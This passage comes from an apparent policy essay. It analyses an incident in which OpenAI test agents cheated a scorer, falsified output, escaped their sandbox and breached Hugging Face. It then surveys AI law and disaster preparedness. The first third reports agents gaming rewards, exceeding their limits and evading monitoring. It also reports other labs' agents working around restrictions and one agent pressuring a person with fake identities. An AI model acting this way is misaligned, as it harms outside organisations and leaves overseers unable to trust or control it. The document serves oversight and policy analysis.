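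The agents overloaded the shared service, and it failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI did not notice the breach of Hugging Face, which lasted from July 11 to 13. When Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a new alert led staff at OpenAI to the agents, which had by then spent days attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

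### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Several people at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening. One team had seen the messages in May, and the June 27 responders had seen them too, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI says such behavior does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may have left it unclear who was responsible for addressing it.

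The repairs of July 5 and 6 resemble laws written only to prevent a repeat of the last disaster. They closed the routes responders knew about but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for new ones. A hospital would be in the same position if, after a scare, it cut its agent off from one backup server without asking why the agent was deleting files.

Whether the staff should have stopped the test on June 27 depends partly on what stopping would have cost. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither at the time. If we take $100 million as a rough measure of the loss from the breach, and assume that a two-week halt would have cost $1 million in delayed research, the halt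 was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a breach by more than one percentage point. If the loss was only $10 million, the halt had to reduce the chance by more than ten points.

The on-call staff may still have made a reasonable decision. If they see 200 such alerts a year and only one leads to a breach, halting for all of them would cost $200 million to prevent a $100 million loss. Outsiders don't know how many such alerts there are. Restarting on July 7 is harder to defend. By then responders knew that agents had been misusing the service and that something had seized control of it, and waiting a few more days to find out why would have cost little.

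### Monitoring that did not cover these tests

OpenAI already had a defense suited to this problem called chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI program reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and flags signs of misbehavior. OpenAI was using it on many training runs and on most internal work by coding agents, but not on these tests. It later judged that the monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

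That judgment is about the monitoring system OpenAI had in late August. By then the company had used what it knew about the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior, so its early July system might have done worse. An alarm would also have helped only if someone acted on it. The test continued after the June 27 alert, which came two weeks before the breach.

OpenAI had removed the safeguards that its customers' models have so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. In later experiments, restoring the standard instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. The purpose of the test explains why the models had fewer restraints, but not why nobody was monitoring their reasoning. A monitor that only reads what a model writes would not have weakened the test in the same way.

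An even easier precaution might have been to remove the tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, or to reward agents for reporting that a task could not be done. The test had 198 such unsolved tasks out of 898, and its creators have said that some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so either change might have prevented much of the behavior. But OpenAI worked out this pattern only afterward, and it needed the unsolved tasks to find out whether a new model could do what earlier ones could not.

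### What OpenAI changed

By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that it had never planned to release. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the breach.

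The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A 30-minute limit would have stopped them before that happened, although the alert came from a different kind of monitor and might not have counted as severe. The rule's value will depend on how many false alarms there are, because a team that gets several a night may start dismissing alerts without much thought.

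OpenAI had probably been doing too little before the breach, judging by how much its effort increased afterward. It already had the monitors, and it had seen precursors in May, June and early July. However, OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the abilities of its next model, Astra, rather than to the breach, and says many of the new training methods were in development well before July.

### What outsiders could check

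METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found a general method of cheating within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

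More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified output, though the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in all. By that count, 12% used the message board and 7% took part in the attack. OpenAI also reported that some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

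The investigation could not check how OpenAI's staff behaved. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13, after the main warnings. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, the extent of the breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies from their review. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

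OpenAI is therefore almost the only source on its own decisions. Its admissions are more credible than its reassurances. It could expect lawsuits, so it had little reason to invent an alert that its staff had failed to act on. But it had reasons to say that its monitors would have worked and that its customers' safeguards would have flagged the attack, so outsiders would need to test both claims. It may also have left out other warnings.

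With those reservations, the case shows that a leading developer can have a suitable defense, receive several warnings and still keep a test running until it harms another company. It cannot show how often this happens, because if another developer stopped a suspicious test in June and nothing went wrong, nobody outside that company would have heard about it.

### Disclosures by other companies

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Yet within about two weeks of the incident's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta had both reported that their own models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, a company it had hired to run the tests, for accidentally giving the model internet access (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*).

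The UK AI Security Institute announced its own incident that same week. One agent had created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and said it contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. That response is encouraging, but the hour doesn't include the time before the institute discovered the problem.

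In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. In July, one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident was unacceptable.

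OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted competitors to search their own records, or made it less embarrassing to admit what they already knew. Either way, the number of known incidents is a minimum. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

### The political response

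Members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill by July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). They had probably been working on it already, which fits Kingdon's view that solutions often exist before the crisis that brings them attention. Other bills followed, including these:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
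|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran (House, July) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models |
| Warner (Senate) | Create independent bodies, through the Federal Trade Commission, to vet companies that sell AI agents |
| Gottheimer and Lawler (House, September) | Have a federal agency write security standards for AI agents, voluntary for most organizations |
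| Sanders (Senate) and Casar (House) | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator sets safety rules |
| Hawley and Murphy (Senate, by October 1) | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law |

*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes the first three. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) covers the Sanders proposal, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covers the liability bill.

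Few of these bills address what went wrong at OpenAI. A government with the power to shut down a model could not have used that power between July 11 and 13, because even OpenAI did not know a breach was happening. The House standards are mainly for organizations that deploy agents, but these agents were in a developer's internal test. Liability is more relevant because it would give a developer a financial reason to investigate an alert like the one on June 27.

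On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1. According to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026), he called it "reckless" that the company had not taken stronger action once its researchers knew about the agents, and complained that it had redacted important details from its report.

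Hawley held a hearing on September 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach may not have met any of those conditions. Senators also argued over whether stricter rules would let China catch up. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate without controls.

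The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group did not ask for money, so even if it wins, the case will do little to make a future breach more expensive.

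Most of this activity produced no results in the short run. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. By September 29, talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). None of the federal bills appears to have become law by early December. After the November midterms, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) still described a federal AI standard as something the elections might bring.

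### Was it an effective warning shot?

OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Some advocates of halting advanced AI development say such an event is more likely to lead to action if it comes early enough to matter, causes visceral harm, happens suddenly, surprises people, is clearly attributable to AI, and turns people against further development.

The incident was probably a timely warning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that developers could fully automate AI research within two years. Congress took eight months to pass a drug law after the 1937 poisonings and 17 months to pass an oil-spill law after the *Exxon Valdez*, even though it had already debated both subjects for years. Four and a half months without an AI law therefore doesn't prove that the warning failed. But if Hobbhahn is right,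 lawmakers don't have time for many failed attempts.

The harm was not very visceral. Nobody died, no essential public service failed, and many people had probably never heard of Hugging Face. A successful attack on a water supply would have been more visceral. Another witness at the hearing described how an attacker used AI against the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, trying thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had taken the simple precaution of changing its default passwords, so there was no disaster to alarm anyone.

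The public learned of OpenAI's role in a single announcement, but the trouble had built up inside the company over weeks, which may be one reason staff underestimated it. The later disclosures could reinforce the warning, or they could make such break-ins seem like a normal part of testing, much as space shuttle managers came to see damaged seals as normal.

People who had never considered the danger had more reason to be surprised by the incident than AI safety researchers, who had predicted this kind of behavior. OpenAI had also published an example of a model cheating for rewards about ten years earlier. Those who were surprised could still dismiss the incident, because OpenAI had told the models to hack and had removed their usual safeguards.

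The incident was unusually easy to attribute to AI. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, and Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems during its own investigation. A criminal who used AI to attack a company would not publish the records. People can agree that AI caused a breach and still disagree about what to fix. Meta called its own case a misconfiguration, which drew attention to the test setup and away from the model.

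Backlash was limited. The Sanders bill was openly hostile to further development, but many people concluded that they needed better defenses. A week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted to strengthen safeguards while continuing to develop AI. This response counts as a failure only for those who want development to stop, since people who wanted developers to monitor their tests properly got much of what they hoped for.

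### Whom such events persuade

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the writer Gwern Branwen doubt that warning shots persuade anyone who isn't already prepared to be persuaded. Much of the reaction to the breach supports their view. Hawley and Sanders had already criticized AI companies before July, and the White House opposed regulation both before and after the breach. Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism*, written the following week, found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

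People can reasonably react differently to the same event. Suppose two people each think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will escape human control. One believes that a breach like this is ten times as likely if the danger is real, so that person should now put the chance at about 53%. The other believes that any capable model would behave this way if someone told it to hack and removed its safeguards, so that person should stay at 10%. A second, independent breach would move the first person to about 92% and leave the second at 10%. To persuade the second person, advocates would have to settle beforehand which kinds of events would count as evidence.

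Elmore's and Gwern's doubts apply less well to OpenAI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the company delayed valuable training and made monitoring compulsory, and one of its researchers, known online as Roon, seemed shaken. But OpenAI had direct evidence from its own systems and had its own embarrassment to make up for. In the insurance experiment described earlier, people likewise gave more weight to losses they had suffered than to losses they had only watched others suffer.

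Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have influenced Congress more than the breach did. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said publicly on September 8 that he was leaving because both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to people familiar with the bipartisan Senate talks, his resignation was the main motive for the bill. Senators might have paid him less attention if OpenAI had not disclosed seven weeks earlier that its agents had broken into another company.

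## How AI law and government planning treat harms not yet seen

California, New York and the European Union had all made rules for advanced AI before the Hugging Face breach, without a past catastrophe to cite. The rules they could agree on depended largely on a dispute over whether lawmakers should act on harms that researchers have only predicted or produced in tests, or wait until someone has suffered them.

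### The case for waiting

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to stop advanced AI models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Several members of Congress from California opposed it, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements to argue against them.

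Advocates of waiting want different things. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think it is meaningless to put a probability on catastrophe from human-level AI, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would add new rules only once researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it poses beyond that of existing computers. In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers call for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies.

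Lawmakers have good reason to consider an AI model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond existing tools. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon with textbooks and a search engine, and a 1.1% chance with the model's help. Keeping the model off the market would remove only the extra 0.1 percentage points. Lawmakers who credited a ban with removing the whole 1.1% would overstate its benefit elevenfold.

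A rule written too early can also turn a guess into law. SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, because developers were then improving models mainly by training larger ones. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), within months developers were getting better results by letting models compute for longer while answering, and they needed less computing to build a model of a given ability. Some of the new models could have fallen below the threshold, which officials could not have revised until 2027.

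Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. Paperwork costing $2 million a year takes 0.4% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 40% from a start-up that earns $5 million. Casado's firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is correct. And if a rule keeps a system off the market, nobody learns how it would have behaved there, which was Wildavsky's complaint about demanding proof of safety before a trial.

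### How a high standard of proof can hide a danger

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence but argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hateful statements, but its subtler biases persist. A failure that has never happened leaves no record of harm, so a regulator who insists on such a record will neglect that failure, however serious it might be.

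The industry also pays for much of the research. According to Casper and colleagues, five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not name.

One paper shows how old the demand for more evidence is by printing three unsigned quotations and inviting readers to guess the sources. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence about AI. By 1965 researchers had already counted many smokers who died of lung cancer. There is no such count for AI systems escaping human control, so an honest skeptic could ask for more evidence in much the same words as a defender of the tobacco industry.

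Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they say that a lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules, which produce the missing evidence. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. A process rule limits how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. Lawmakers could adopt all of them without first agreeing on which danger is real.

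Without a legal duty to test and keep records, a company can be better off not looking for flaws. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may later help an opponent in court, and a supplier that never tests a hospital's AI agent for hidden instructions creates no such evidence. Such a duty would remove that advantage, especially if courts could compare one developer's records with another's. Casper and colleagues found that none of the governments they examined allowed that comparison in February 2025. By their count, the EU fully met nine of their 15 policy goals, China three, and Britain and the United States one each. Most of the EU's rules had not yet taken effect.

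They consider the burden of these rules light, partly because the largest developers had already promised many of the same measures. The burden would be heavier for a small company, and developers can produce a lot of paperwork without revealing much. Like the test in the earlier model of waiting, a process rule is worthwhile only if someone would act differently based on what it reveals.

### California's middle position

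When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice, which became the California report of June 2025. Five of its contributors, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had also written *A Path*. Casper and colleagues placed these contributors among the advocates of waiting, yet the five helped explain in the report how a government could act before seeing any harm.

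Bommasani and colleagues count observed harms as evidence, along with historical comparisons, models, simulations and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. ExxonMobil's scientists modeled the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. By this standard, the tester who got the hospital's agent to delete backups produced evidence that a lawmaker may use.

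They also describe an incident after which the government did little to fix the cause. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program to count the computers connected to the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had identified such weaknesses long before. The government prosecuted Morris but left the internet's basic security as it was, and once businesses had built on the same design, the design became hard to change. This is Collingridge's dilemma, except that people already knew about the problem when it was still easy to fix.

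Bommasani and colleagues chose these cases knowing how they ended, and a list of confident forecasts that failed would support a different conclusion. Climate models also rest on well-understood physics, while the report concedes that methods for testing AI are still immature. The report specifies which kinds of evidence lawmakers may use but not how much they need for a given rule. Like Casado, it advises them to focus on marginal risk, and like Casper and colleagues, it advises them to adopt rules that generate evidence.

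Lawmakers knew more when the final report came out in June 2025 than they did at the time of the veto in September 2024. In those nine months, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and researchers found that models could often detect when someone was testing them. Gaining such knowledge before acting is the benefit that governments get from waiting, known as option value. But much of this knowledge came from tests that companies had chosen to publish.

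### How Britain's risk list builds in waiting

The way a government plans can also delay its preparations. Britain keeps a classified list of possible emergencies, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away or with a yearly probability below 1 in 100,000.

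A government description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), largely supports them. To get on the list, a risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years, which generally meant at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone intended and was able to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable to it. Officials could set a risk aside for later review if there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it".

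For AI, that last rule probably matters more than the probability floor. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if nobody took new precautions. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the annual chance would be about 4 in 100,000, still above the floor. But an official could fairly reply that nobody can assess such a risk, and leave it off the list.

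Like the threshold of concern in the insurance experiments, the floor applies regardless of the size of the loss. A 1-in-200,000 yearly chance of killing everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, would fall below it, even though the expected toll is about 345 deaths a year. The separate test for attacks favors familiar dangers. Intelligence services might discover the intent of a terrorist who uses AI, but an AI system that escapes control may have no human perpetrator, so that risk would have to qualify by its probability, which nobody can calculate.

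The two-year limit is now partly out of date. It was still in use when the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* examined the system in 2021. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the committee behind that study complained that "we have rarely been thinking beyond a two-year timeframe". According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but still only two for malicious acts, which can change faster. The guide's lowest probability band covers anything under 0.2%, so it is unclear whether officials still apply the old minimum probability.

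Extending a planning horizon from two years to five can leave enough time to prepare. Suppose a danger is six years away and a defense takes four years to build. With a two-year horizon, planners wouldn't list the danger until two years before it arrives, too late to finish the defense. A five-year horizon would give them enough time to build it, with a year to spare.

The Cabinet Office (2023) narrowed the register to acute risks, meaning sudden events that may need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it separately. In February 2026 a minister, Dan Jarvis, was asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's AI risk register covered loss of control (Parallel Parliament,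 *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The edition published that July still classed AI as a chronic risk, though departments have to consider how AI could cause or worsen sudden emergencies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that same month needed only three days, which is closer to an emergency than to a slow pressure.

Several of the register's new entries are based on past events. One on "digital resilience failure" draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024, and one on cyberattacks against water systems draws on reported attacks. The register also includes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a 5% to 25% chance over five years. British planners can therefore include a new danger, at least when they have seen others of its kind. But listing a danger does not guarantee preparation. The House of Lords committee found that COVID-19 caught the country unprepared even though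 a pandemic had been on the register for more than a decade.

### What the EU requires before and after harm

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires much more before any harm occurs. It bans a few uses of AI. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, must manage the risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them adversarially and reduce any large-scale risks they find. Both groups must also report any "serious incident" to the authorities.

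Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. These harms closely resemble those in the OECD's definition, but most must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must also be irreversible. The hospital's near miss caused none of these harms, so the provider would not have to report it.

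Leaving near misses and precursors out of the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems fits poorly with the European Commission's own goal. According to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the duty's first aim is to "detect risks early", and these events are the earliest signs of many risks. Excluding them does keep the number of reports manageable, which matters if a regulator has few people to read them.

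The hospital's provider might not have to report even a real deletion under those rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure, education and employment, but ordinary record-keeping does not clearly fit the list. AI can also count as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that category, excluding systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, automation or "service efficiency". A company could say that an agent that files referral letters serves only those purposes.

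The same regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113* of the Act, these rules will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation did not delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

Sources disagree about whether the delay covers incident reporting for high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues write that the duty has applied since August 2, 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates. The amended text suggests that both could be partly right, because *Article 113* postpones the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk but not the part that contains the reporting duty. Until the classification rules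 apply, providers have no high-risk systems to report on, so the central bank's dates are probably the ones that matter in practice.

Lawmakers justified the postponement by saying that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. They did not cite doubts about the harms. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also describes a wish to have the standards ready first. This is reasonable, since a company can't easily follow a rule that nobody has translated into engineering terms. But waiting for the standards gives anyone who can slow their development a way to delay the law.

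The EU moved faster against a harm that people could already see. The July regulation added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, less than five months after lawmakers adopted it. Many high-risk rules also address known problems, such as discrimination in hiring, so the contrast is only partly between seen and unseen harms. A ban on one abuse is also simpler to write than standards for dozens of uses.

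### Laws passed without a catastrophe

In the United States, most AI legislation before July 2026 came from the states. The table compares the main American bills with the EU's rules for the most powerful models.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties before harm | Duty after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Build in a way to shut the model down; do not release it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable; hire outside auditors | Report within 72 hours |
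| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments; protect whistleblowers | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 | Largely the same as SB 53 | Report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | In force since August 2025 | Test the model; assess and reduce large-scale risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay |

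In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, saying that the new law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry grow. SB 53 follows much of the advice on transparency in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The main thing it dropped from SB 1047 was the power to keep a model off the market because of a harm the model might cause.

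SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and explains why. The median framework scored 18% in SaferAI's evaluation, so a company could comply with the law by following a rather weak framework. The law's full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

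In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. She presented the result as a common standard for the two states while the federal government lagged behind.

### Prevention or disclosure

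The two American acts that became law mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and let them decide how much prevention is enough. Prevention can still win political support before a disaster, since legislators in both California and New York passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Neither ban got past the state's governor, the only person the industry needed to persuade at that stage. The EU, which has few leading developers of its own to lose, kept a legal duty to reduce risks.

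Casper and colleagues would see disclosure as the right place to start, because they think process rules should come first and stricter ones should follow if the evidence supports them. At this stage, a government that is patiently gathering evidence would pass the same law as one that can go no further without an incident. Their responses would differ later, when the disclosures revealed something alarming.

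China may be preparing to go further, but it has announced plans rather than a new law. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Chinese officials are willing to cite a harm that nobody has seen, but they have yet to write the standards that will determine whether it can block a profitable release.

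The Hugging Face breach was an early test of whether disclosure laws collect the evidence that would justify stricter rules. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone has died or been injured. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach injured nobody and grew out of a hacking test, which helps explain why the law did not require OpenAI to report it. State officials could read about it only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish what they knew.

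## Cases in which preparation came before the disaster

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes done much more than disclose a risk before a predicted disaster happened. In the 1990s they spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might have failed on January 1, 2000. They also restricted chemicals that were expected to damage the ozone layer, paused some experiments in genetic engineering, and searched for asteroids that could hit the Earth. American officials had good warnings of a pandemic before 2020 but prepared much less.

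### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900, a problem known as Y2K. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives an early example from 1992, when a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88". Thomas ran the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K and so had a professional stake in its importance.

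The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, including $8.5 billion from the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Most of the rest came from the businesses that owned the computers. The Commerce Department's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* explains that the government left responsibility with the owners so that nobody would neglect repairs in the hope of a rescue.

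Auditors and Congress both put pressure on owners. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients to get their essential systems certified or risk not having their accounts approved. Congress held more than 100 hearings in four years, and a House subcommittee graded federal agencies on report cards. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that 21% of the main agencies' critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999. Companies had feared being sued if they shared test results, so in 1998 Congress limited their liability for honest disclosures.

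Engineers could also see the failure in advance by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator tried it the following year, and the reactor shut down. Peter de Jager, who had publicized the problem early, told The Irish Times' *Y2K* that organizations paid "because they tested their systems with '00' dates" and the systems stopped. Many tests found little, though. Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and only about three would have gone wrong.

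### Whether the repairs were worth it

Y2K caused many small failures but no disaster. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had said so publicly in 1999, so his argument does not rest only on hindsight. He thought organizations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the others if they failed. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country had no serious trouble. Most of the small businesses that had done nothing to prepare also had no serious trouble.

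Defenders of the spending say that Italy depended less on computers and could use tools that others had developed. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but eventually only a few cents. Quiggin replies that Australia could also have waited for the cheaper tools. Any one country could have waited, but somebody had to pay to develop them.

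Italy had also made some preparations. The center estimated spending at $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States, using telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. But these figures appear to cover only 1999, when Italy was starting and the United States had been working for years. Dividing the American total of $100 billion by the country's 172 million lines gives about $580 per line, so the real gap may have been much wider than two to one.

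Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Consultants had predicted that 35% of failures would occur that year, and he knew of no critical failures by then, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But by the rule of three, a count of zero is consistent with an expected number as high as three. If three critical failures made up 35% of the total, another five or six would follow in 2000. The lack of known critical failures in 1999 also followed years of repairs.

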